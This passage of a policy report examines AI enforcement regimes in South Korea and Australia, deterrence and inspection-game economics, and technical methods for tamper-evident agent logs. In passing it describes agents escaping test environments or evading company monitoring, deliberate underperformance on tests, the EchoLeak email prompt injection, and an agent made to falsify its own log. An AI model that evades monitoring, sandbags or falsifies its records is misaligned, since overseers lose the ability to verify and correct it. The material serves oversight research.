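Article 34 applies to more companies. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, recruitment and lending, and requires companies to arrange human oversight and document their safety measures. The decree under the Act requires them to keep these documents for five years, ten times the EU's minimum for logs, but the Act does not require an automatic record of each decision. If a hospital's AI missed a tumour, an investigator could read the risk plan but might find no record of what the system did that day.

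The ministry can demand material or send officials into a company's premises when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, who submits the Article 32 results for them.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and Article 43 allows it only for failing to tell users that a product uses certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that never assessed its model would therefore face a fine only if the ministry found out and issued an order, and the developer ignored it.

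The Act also sets no fine for refusing to hand over information. The ministry can order a correction only after it has established a violation, which is harder to do without that information. The EU avoids this problem by fining refusal separately. In Korea, a company with revenue of $40 billion would have almost no financial reason to cooperate, though it might still worry about its reputation or its relations with the government.

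Even these fines have not started, because the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. The earliest they could begin is late January 2027. Until the grace period ends, the ministry says it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. Companies will have time to learn the rules, but there will be little evidence from the Act's first year of whether they comply.

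### Australia's promised AI Standards

Australia's plan began as a policy on data centres. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and two ministers announced national standards for AI that would build on the government's existing expectations of data centres (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*). A September consultation paper then suggested safety conditions for developers authorised to carry out large-scale training in Australia, including a duty to disclose certain incidents (Mondaq, *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation*, 2026). That duty would not have applied to developers that trained their models elsewhere and sold them to Australians.

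The plan grew after the government learned in late September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal. On 10 November ministers said the law would apply to every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment
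- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. The institute would need enough skilled staff, and the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan.

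In a speech on 8 October, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, had argued that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under competitive pressure, while detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. The state would instead set a standard for a company's safety process, and the company would find, test and report its own risks, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026). He compared this with workplace safety and banking supervision. The bill will determine whether Australia's regulator could reject a weak process, which no official can do under the US state laws.

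The duty to report incidents may be broad. It would cover "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*. A government review, whose 18 recommendations ministers have accepted, also suggested protections to encourage companies to report near misses. If the law required companies to report near misses, a developer would have to tell the government about an agent that tried to escape a test and failed, which most existing laws do not require. But nobody has yet defined an incident or said how many hours "rapidly" means.

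The same review proposed considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit the offence if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Intent would be very difficult to prove when an agent acted without instructions.

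### The parliamentary committee's version

A parliamentary committee on AI went into more detail in its final report, which made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators inside frontier laboratories with "employee-like access" to systems and activities, clear deadlines for incident reports, and independent audits. Developers that train abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, so they would not have to host a separate team for each country. This would work only if the foreign institute had enough access and could share its findings. CAISI, for one, still depends on voluntary agreements.

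The committee also recommends barring regulators from using certain information that companies must report as grounds for a penalty. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. A developer that expects a large fine has a strong reason not to report an incident that outsiders may never discover, and this protection would weaken that reason. However, a regulator might know exactly what a company did wrong and still have to prove it from other evidence. That would be hard if the company had kept no logs, and none of the six announced duties expressly requires them.

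OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the June breach, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In late November, Neely reported in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026) that the Australian government still intended to legislate in early 2027.

Australia's Parliament passed a separate law, the Digital Duty of Care Bill, on 25 November. It covers AI chatbots as well as social media and games. Companies must send the online safety regulator a risk assessment at least once a year and notify it before making significant changes that could create new risks, according to *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026). The maximum fine is the greater of A$109.2 million and 5% of global turnover, compared with the EU's 3% for general-purpose models. However,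 the law addresses harm to users, such as child sexual exploitation and encouragement of terrorism, so a company could comply without testing whether its model can hack.

### Approval before release and use inside the company

| | China | South Korea | Australia (proposed AI Standards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an authority approve before release? | In practice yes, for generative AI services open to the public | No | Not among the announced duties |
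| Does it cover internal deployment? | The filing rules exclude it | Doubtful if the developer never offers the model to others | Probably, but no bill text exists |
| What records must companies keep? | Network logs for six months | Safety documents on high-impact AI for five years | Undecided |

China requires approval at public release, and Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could use its most capable model for a year to write code and train other models without filing anything, though the six-month rule on network logs would still apply to its computers. The exemption fits the filing's main purpose of controlling what the public reads, but makes much less sense for hacking or loss of control, because a model can do that kind of damage before any customer has used it.

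The Korean Act requires risk management throughout a system's life, which seems to include the months before release. But the Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it keeps to itself.

Australia's proposal is the most promising of the three on this point. Its security controls "across all stages of development and deployment" would cover a model in training, and evaluators with access like an employee's could see how staff use it. The committee also wants to make early access for security agencies a condition of training new models in Australia. The agencies would learn about a dangerous model before its release, but neither the committee's advice nor the government's announcement gives them a clear power to stop it.

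## What the theory of deterrence and inspection predicts

Economists have studied how fines and inspections affect behaviour since the 1960s, and their models offer some guidance on AI rules that are too new to have much of a record. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) expresses this as a formula. If a company gains g from a violation and has a probability p of paying a fine F, the fine deters the violation only if pF is greater than g.

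This example assumes that a developer gains 500 million dollars or euros, treated here as equal, by skipping or delaying a safety test. A company with annual revenue of 40 billion earns that much in less than five days.

| Maximum penalty | Rule or bill | Probability of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | California, one violation | None is high enough |
| 365 million | FRONTIER Act, one year at 1 million a day | None is high enough |
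| 900 million | FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 90 days at 10 million a day | Above 56% |
| 1.2 billion | EU AI Act, model provider with a turnover of 40 billion | Above 42% |

These probabilities are hard to reach because officials must both detect the violation and prove it. An 80% chance of detection and a 70% chance of proof give a combined chance of 56%. The table also assumes that the authority imposes the maximum fine. If the Commission typically imposed a quarter of its maximum, the fine would be 300 million, and the company would still profit from the violation even if it were certain to pay. Delay also weakens deterrence. For a company that discounts future money by 10% a year, a fine of 1.2 billion paid in five years is worth about 745 million today, which raises the required probability to 67%.

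Small fines can still deter small violations. If a company would save only $100,000 by not filing a report, a fine of $1 million is enough when the chance of paying it is above 10%. California's penalties may therefore deter missed filings reasonably well, but they are far too small to make a company delay a valuable model.

Becker's approach seems to let governments save money by raising the fine and inspecting less often. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that the ideal fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If officials caught one violator in four, a violation that did 1 billion of damage would call for a fine of 4 billion. But they point out that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, and they find that it can be worth adding the threat of prison when the harm is more than any company could pay for.

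Large fines also give companies a reason to spend more on avoiding detection. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (2016) describes earlier models that include this effect, in which raising fines and monitoring less does not necessarily save money.

One drawback of more frequent inspections, compared with higher fines, is that an inspection can benefit the party inspected by settling how the law applies to it. *Certainty & Severity of Sanctions* (Raskolnikov and Dari Mattiacci, 2021) gives the example of a taxpayer who is unsure whether the tax authority will accept that some income is a capital gain. If the authority accepts this in an audit, that removes the doubt for future years too, so the taxpayer may partly welcome an audit. Similarly, a developer unsure whether its internal use of a model counts as "extensive" under California law might not mind an inspection that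 settled the question.

### The inspection game

Becker's formula treats the chance of inspection as fixed, but a regulator can change how often it inspects. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this changes the conclusion. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain as a probability because the weather does not react to the decision, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who do react. Tsebelis gave the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather.

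In a simple version of the game, a company that commits a violation gains g and pays F if the regulator inspects. An inspection costs the regulator c, and catching a violation is worth B to it. Each side chooses without knowing what the other will do.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | Company: g − F; regulator: B − c | Company: g; regulator: 0 |
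| Company complies | Company: 0; regulator: −c | Company: 0; regulator: 0 |

If F is greater than g and B is greater than c, no fixed pair of choices is stable. When companies comply, inspections waste money, so the regulator stops inspecting. Companies then start to violate the rules, which makes inspections worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

In the only stable outcome, the regulator inspects some cases and some companies violate the rules, at rates where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. Let q be the share of cases that the regulator inspects. A company gains g − qF on average from a violation and 0 from compliance, so it is indifferent when q = g/F. Let v be the share of companies that violate. The regulator gains vB − c on average from an inspection, so it is indifferent when v = c/B.

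The formula for the violation rate does not include the fine. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 5 million and catching a violator is worth 50 million to it. If a company gains 500 million from a violation and the fine is 1.2 billion, the regulator inspects 42% of cases and 10% of companies violate. If the legislature doubles the fine to 2.4 billion, the regulator inspects only 21% of cases, and 10% of companies still violate. Tsebelis accepts that a higher fine may reduce violations at first, until the police notice and enforce less, and shows that rewards for compliance have the same weakness because they also lead the police to enforce less.

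In this model, a government that wants fewer violations should make inspections cheaper or make catching a violation more valuable to the regulator. If good logs halved the cost of an inspection to 2.5 million, violations would fall from 10% to 5%. A duty to keep logs could therefore reduce violations more than doubling the fine would, provided the logs saved inspectors that much work.

### When a higher fine still works

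Tsebelis's result holds only if the fine exceeds the gain from violating. If the gain is 500 million and the fine is 1 million, every company violates however often the regulator inspects. Raising the fine to 600 million would make a large difference, because inspections could then deter violations. The result is therefore a poor reason to leave the state penalties as they are.

A regulator may also be unable to inspect as often as the formula requires. If the AI Office could examine only one case in five, it could not reach the 42% inspection rate needed with a fine of 1.2 billion, and violating would always pay. A fine above 2.5 billion would bring the required rate below 20%, which the Office could manage. Becker's original advice to raise the fine is therefore partly right for an understaffed regulator.

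The game also changes if the regulator can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Illinois's yearly audit and the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports do not depend on an official deciding that an inspection is worth the money. A regulator that cared about preventing violations could deter every company in the model by committing to inspect slightly more often than g/F. But a regulator that gained only from catching violators would do better to inspect slightly less often than g/F, so that companies kept committing violations. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version in which the inspector moves first, and its title states the risk of paying inspectors by results. The advice to make catches more valuable can therefore backfire when the regulator sets its inspection rate in advance.

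*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) challenges Tsebelis's result. It simulates a limited number of players, so chance matters more than in the standard theory, and finds that high penalties are very effective at suppressing crime. A result for small populations seems relevant because there are only a few frontier developers. But players in evolutionary models of this kind gradually adopt strategies that have worked, which only loosely describes how companies with large legal departments make decisions.

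### When it pays to refuse a test

A company that refuses a test may avoid both a bad result and the delay that testing causes. Suppose the company loses R if it refuses and D from the delay if it takes part, and the test has a probability q of revealing something that leads to a penalty F. The company gains by refusing if R is less than qF + D.

For the model provider in the first table, both R and F could reach 1.2 billion. If delay costs 500 million and the chance of a bad result is 30%, taking part costs 860 million on average, and the company cooperates. If the chance is 60%, taking part costs 1.22 billion, and the company refuses. Equal maximum fines are therefore not quite enough to ensure cooperation, and the companies that expect the worst results are the most likely to refuse.

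This calculation assumes that refusing ends the matter. If the Commission later proved the underlying violation from other evidence, the company could have to pay both fines. A daily penalty also discourages refusal, because the total grows each day the company refuses.

Under the voluntary US system, companies face no legal penalty for refusing testing and no fine for a bad result at CAISI. Their decision therefore depends mostly on how much testing would delay a model's release. If officials used export controls to hold back models that did badly in tests, companies would have more reason to refuse testing. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would reverse this incentive.

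### What silence reveals

An authority can also respond to a refusal by assuming the worst. Courts do this when they draw an adverse inference, concluding that missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld or destroyed it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that such suspicion can make companies disclose information even without a legal duty.

If ten developers have safety scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and customers assume that any silent developer has the average score of 55, those with 60 or more will publish their scores. The rest average 30, so the developers with 40 and 50 then publish too. This repeats until only the developer with a score of 10 stays silent. It has nothing to gain by publishing, because everyone can infer its score.

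This reasoning holds only if customers or officials know that the developer has a score. If some developers never ran the test, one with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. The reasoning also requires that developers cannot lie about their scores and that publishing has few drawbacks for them. A developer might withhold a good result because the details would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.

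Suspicion also does little to help an authority that has to prove its case. A provider's failure to answer a question may not be enough for the Commission to order it to reduce a risk. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, US federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deleted its logs before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit would probably not face that presumption.

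A legal duty to run a test and keep the results would remove the most important of these obstacles. Officials would know that the results should exist, so a company could no longer plausibly claim to have none.

### Self-reporting and the reward for not looking

In Kaplow and Shavell's model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), violators report themselves if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent. If a company that hid a violation had a 25% chance of a fine of 1.2 billion, it would report as long as the penalty for reporting was no more than 300 million. Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for reporting equal to the expected penalty for silence. Companies would then have as much reason as before to obey the law, and the regulator would save the cost of investigating those that came forward.

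The deterrence model also applies to accidents that companies must report, such as a chemical spill. If a company that hides an incident has a 10% chance of paying $1 million under California's law, its expected penalty is $100,000. Reporting that an AI model had evaded the company's monitoring could easily cost more than that in staff time and new restrictions.

If the penalty for a self-reported violation is too low, however, a company can deliberately break the rule, report itself and pay the penalty. The Australian committee's proposal to protect companies that report carries this risk. The risk is small for near misses, which nobody plans, but greater when a company knowingly skips a required test. Regulators also cannot rely on self-reporting alone, because a company that never expects an inspection has no reason to come forward.

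Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they have done, but a developer running thousands of agents may not know. California's reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company doesn't have to report incidents it hasn't discovered. If monitoring costs 10 million a year and reveals incidents that cost another 50 million to report and fix, a company saves 60 million by not monitoring, unless the incidents themselves cause losses or an outsider notices them.

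The same reasoning applies to logs, which help the company find an incident and help the regulator prove it. A company that keeps no logs is less likely to have to report an incident or pay a fine. Most developers have their own reasons to keep some logs, such as repairing faults and catching intruders, so few are likely to stop. But they may keep fewer logs, or delete them sooner, than an investigator would want. Even Illinois's stricter deadline, which starts when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, depends on what the company has chosen to learn. A law could instead count the deadline from when a careful company would have known, or directly penalise the failure to monitor.

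### Lawful ways around a rule

Fines cannot deter legal conduct. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might practise "avoision" under the EU AI Act, counting only conduct that obeys the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and makes economic sense. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, so companies have a considerable incentive to look for legal ways around the Act. The paper groups the conduct by whether a company targets the Act's scope, exemptions or categories.

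In avoision that targets scope, a company tries to escape the Act entirely. The Act covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A company could have staff outside the EU read the output and make the final decision, then argue that only a human decision reached the EU. The argument might fail, because the preamble says that, to prevent circumvention, the Act should cover output intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues compare this tactic to that of seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.

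A company may accept that the Act could apply to it but claim an exemption. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A commercial laboratory could classify work as research while knowing that some results were likely to end up in its products. Japan earlier used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

Avoision that targets categories reduces a company's duties without removing them. For example, a developer could use a very large model to train a smaller one that performed nearly as well but stayed below the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a smaller model on the basis of its capabilities, but it must first notice the model. Yew and colleagues add that spreading training over many devices could make the total computation hard to measure, which would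 give a developer an excuse for not knowing it had crossed the threshold. In an earlier case, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle so that it counted as a light truck under US environmental rules and avoided the stricter rules for passenger cars.

Yew and colleagues also put deliberate underperformance on tests in the last group, but this probably isn't lawful. A company that made its model do badly on purpose and presented the results to the Commission as genuine would be supplying misleading information, which is itself an infringement.

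They found little documented avoision under the Act so far, and courts have not yet decided which of these arguments would succeed. They mostly propose clearer definitions, technical standards and independent risk assessments. Higher fines could make the problem worse by giving companies more reason to pay for advice on staying just outside a rule's scope.

### A simulated regulator

The models above have one regulator and one kind of company. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, a regulator, an organisation that runs benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. The decisions of the developers, funders and regulator are made by large language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

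The simulated regulator sees published scores, market shares, incidents and news coverage. It cannot see what a model can really do or how a developer spends its money. As incidents become more frequent, it can move from asking for voluntary commitments to publishing warnings, requiring safety disclosures, ordering audits and imposing sanctions. Its audits are advisory and cannot block a model, but each one slows the developer's research by 15% for three months. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit only five months later, after many customers had already left.

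Dave and colleagues did not test whether the regulator made anyone safer. Their simulation assumes that a developer under sanction has 25% fewer incidents, so a fall in simulated incidents after a sanction would not be evidence that sanctions work. They suggest studying disclosure laws and audits in later experiments.

One study tested whether benchmarks should be secret. Developers can train for a public benchmark, so its scores may overstate how useful a model is to customers. In the runs with language models, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. One of the three was a medical benchmark whose private version gave more weight to general reasoning, where the developers were strong, and less to medical knowledge, where they were weaker. Scores therefore rose although the models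 were no more useful to doctors.

This is a useful warning for governments that plan to keep their tests secret, because a secret test can still measure the wrong thing. But Dave and colleagues chose the weights that produced the effect, and they present their results as hypotheses to check against real benchmarks. The simulated market also has no authority that must approve a model before release, so the results may not apply to a licensing system.

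### What the models leave out

None of these models can estimate the probability that a real company will be fined, because regulators know how many violators they caught but not how many they missed. An authority that fined three companies last year may have caught all the violators or only 3% of them.

The simple models also treat a company as one person, although the people who decide may not be the ones penalized. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date might accept a risk that could cost shareholders 1.2 billion. The threat of prison might also lead a manager to refuse a risk that shareholders would take.

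The models of fines also describe deliberate choices. When an agent breaks out of a test environment without being told to, nobody at the company has weighed the gain against the fine. A penalty can make the company more careful beforehand, but the formula can't be used to work out how much care would have been enough.

Becker and Tsebelis also predict different effects from a higher fine. Which of them is right depends on whether regulators inspect less after fines go up, and the AI Office has no history of raised fines that would show this.

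## Technical studies of logs: what they can prove and what they miss

In the inspection game, a duty to keep logs reduces violations only if the logs make inspections cheaper. That depends on what the logs contain and how much an inspector can trust them.

### What an investigator needs

Even a detailed log is of little use to an investigator who doesn't know which version of the model was running.

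*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which version was in use at the time, what standing instructions it had, and who approved its release. In many companies these facts are scattered across engineering tools, settings files and emails. The researchers built a small open-source library that records them in one log, along with human decisions such as approvals and exceptions to the usual controls. They showed that developers can add it to common software with few changes, but did not test whether it helps anyone investigate. They also warn that a log gives the order of events and not their causes. If the bank changed the chatbot's instructions on Monday and the bad advice began on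 Tuesday, investigators would have good reason to suspect the change but would still have to test it.

The instructions an agent received can matter as much as its version. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain the failure from public notices but could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two faults would probably need different repairs. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to tell them apart.

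*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends logging which tools an agent could use, which ones it did use, and the account behind each step. If an agent deleted a customer's file through an employee's account, investigators using a log without that detail might blame the employee.

Logged approvals are easy to misread. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and attachment of certain external emails before they are sent. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions recorded no approval. Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete. The chat log proves only that the software recorded a confirmation under somebody's account, and even a proper approval would not show what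 the person understood.

Kainan and Hershman propose linking the log of each agent session to its result, such as a change in a company's code. If the company later learned that an attacker had compromised a tool, it could look up every session that used the tool and every change those sessions produced.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts logging failures into five kinds: missing events, missing fields, retention that is too short, records made by hand or only for a sample, and logs with no link to the system's version. Its software looks for these and other compliance gaps in a company's answers to a questionnaire. On 41 items from nine AI systems, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, against 0.53 for the best alternative. But the software checks only what a company writes about itself, so it would not catch a company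 that described its logs falsely.

### Investigating from outside and inside

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, show how much an investigator's conclusions depend on access to the AI system. In their invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

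| Investigator | What it can examine | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, from outside | The assistant's inputs, outputs and timing | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but the cause is unclear (low confidence) |
| Financial firm, with partial access | Also prompts, logs, reference documents and tool calls | The firm's documents alone do not reproduce the behaviour, and its policy checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
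| Model provider, with full access | Also the model's weights and training data | Someone had planted harmful examples in the training data (high confidence) |

The framework ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears, but it is a proposal that nobody has tested on a set of real investigations. A chip's working memory may be overwritten within a single request. The full text that the model saw is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, and although the provider normally holds them, the AI Office could ask for a model's weights a year after an incident. A logging duty therefore matters most for short-lived evidence such as prompts, which no order can recover if nobody recorded them.

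The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model by then, so an authority that tests it in October might not be testing the version that caused harm in June. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a time-stamped link, which outsiders can verify, between a piece of behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. The EU AI Act does not define such a mechanism.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

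A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a small change normally gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, so a change to one record affects every later hash. Ojewale and colleagues' library uses SHA-256, a standard method with about 10^77 possible hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash.

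A toy version, which is easier to check by hand, starts the chain from 7. For each new record, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the record, and keeps the last three digits.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 40 emails to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads 12 files | 31 × 7 + 12 = 229 → **229** | **229** |
| 2. Agent sends 40 emails | 31 × 229 + 40 = 7,139 → **139** | 31 × 229 + 4 = 7,103 → **103** |
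| 3. Agent deletes 3 files | 31 × 139 + 3 = 4,312 → **312** | 31 × 103 + 3 = 3,196 → **196** |

Suppose the company gives the final hash, 312, to a regulator as soon as the third record is complete. If someone later changes the second record, its hash becomes 103, while the third record still contains the original hash, 139. A person who controlled the whole log could hide this mismatch by recalculating the later hashes. The chain would then end in 196, and the regulator would see that this does not match 312.

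The check depends on an outsider holding the latest hash. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs made with AI agents, warns that its own chain would not expose a rewrite by someone who controlled both the log and the checking software. The outsider also needs the number of records, because a shortened chain passes the check: without its third record, the toy log still ends correctly, at 139. A company that lodges a hash once a day could still rewrite that day's records before lodging it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states that a tamper-evident log run by the company itself does not remove the need to trust the company.

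### Why an unaltered log may be incomplete

A hash chain protects only the records that the software writes to the log. If the agent had sent 40 emails that the software never recorded, the log would contain two records and pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao proves that better signatures cannot reveal actions left out of a log. Suppose a company's log lists two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical either way, so an auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict in both cases. The claim that a person approved every email is true only in the first case, so the auditor cannot safely confirm it. Lodging the log's hash with an outsider doesn't help, because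 identical logs have the same hash.

A company would need evidence about every email to prove that it complied with the policy, but an authority may be able to prove a violation from a few records. One email in an independent delivery record is enough if the policy covers it and a complete list of approvals does not include it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They then added a hash chain to one agent program and made the program falsify its own log. The program left out a model reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed the check in all 28.

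Gaps in logs also arose without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the logs from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Careful reading did not reliably distinguish altered logs from untouched ones. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the changes and wrongly flagged 10% of the untouched logs. One AI model caught 85% of the changes but also flagged 42% of the untouched logs. A regulator who relied on it would waste a lot of time investigating honest companies.

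### Comparing a log with other records

An independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a record outside the agent software's control, covering the traffic between the software and the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They then checked the agent's log against this record and the record against the log. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when the researchers applied the exceptions they had named beforehand. No task lasted more than seven minutes, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days.

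The method also assumes that whoever runs the independent record is honest. As a check, the researchers obtained the model vendor's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched. A business that rents a model could use such copies in the same way. A frontier developer that uses its own model internally has no outside vendor. It both writes the log and holds the vendor's copy, so regulators need records from someone else.

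Computing bills are one possible source of evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies could keep records for regulators and verify some of their customers' claims, partly with data they already collect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "compute accounting", which compares all the computing an organisation used with the uses it declares.

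Suppose a cloud company bills a developer for 1,000 accelerator-hours in a week (one accelerator-hour is one AI chip used for an hour), but the developer's logged runs add up to only 820. The developer might have left reserved chips idle, or some runs might have crashed before saving a log. If the developer shows that idle chips account for 150 of the missing 180 hours and crashed runs for 20, only 10 remain unexplained. Regulators can check that explanation against the cloud company's network records. Heavy traffic to and from supposedly idle chips would be a good reason to investigate further.

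A gap alone does not prove a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might honestly declare 10^25 operations for a training run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Comparing hours avoids this problem but gives less information about how much work the chips did.

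An auditor can estimate how much computing might fit into a gap with the formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would perform about 2.6 × 10^20 operations in 180 hours, far too few to train a frontier model. But a company that ran 44,000 such chips all year could fit a training run of 10^26 operations into an 18% gap. An agent that breaks into another company's systems may need so little computing that its activity could fit into a gap of less than 1%. Compute accounting can therefore help find large undeclared training runs, but it cannot replace a log of what agents do.

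*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes auditing only customers above a set level of use, because the checks are intrusive. It also proposes that cloud companies share information, since one company's records do not show what a customer ran elsewhere. Neither step helps if a developer uses its own data centres instead of a cloud company's.

Other suppliers may still have relevant records. In China, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), provincial authorities inspect electricity and network-traffic meters, and random visits cover at least a tenth of machine rooms. These checks support national statistics on computing capacity, so they were not designed to find unlogged AI use.

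Electricity readings alone are weak evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, these readings could leave room for undeclared work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. This fell to about 6% under much stricter checks that included re-running the declared work. In tests described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a sensor on one chip detected all 188 undeclared training episodes, but it can fail without warning if inspectors start from a corrupted recording of permitted work.

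### Use that an authority's log may not cover

Internal deployment is the largest gap in logging requirements for frontier models. EU and US state rules generally do not require a developer to log the agents it uses internally, though it may keep excellent logs anyway.

When people run a downloadable model on their own computers, the developer has no record of what they do with it. These users may keep their own logs, but an authority has to find the users first. An investigator can download the same version and test it with full access to the weights, which may show what the model can do but not what a particular copy did.

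When a service is hosted abroad, the model, the logs and the people harmed may all be in different countries. An authority can put pressure on a foreign company that does business in its market, but it usually cannot search a server overseas. If the company has no local business, the authority may need help from a foreign government, and the logs could expire before that help arrives.

Even well-designed logs can be deleted before investigators need them, especially where the EU's six-month minimum does not apply. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, with a longer period from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that make financial decisions. An extension works only if someone notices the problem before the logs are deleted. A company that later looks for incidents everyone missed, as Anthropic did when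 it reviewed past evaluations, can search only the runs it has kept.

### Privacy, secrecy, cost and theft

Logs can contain medical questions, business plans and employees' mistakes. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using them to monitor workers or users. They recommend recording details such as times and versions rather than full text, and logging who reads the records. Leaving out the full text protects privacy but can remove the most important evidence. In the EchoLeak case, for example, the cause was in the text of an email.

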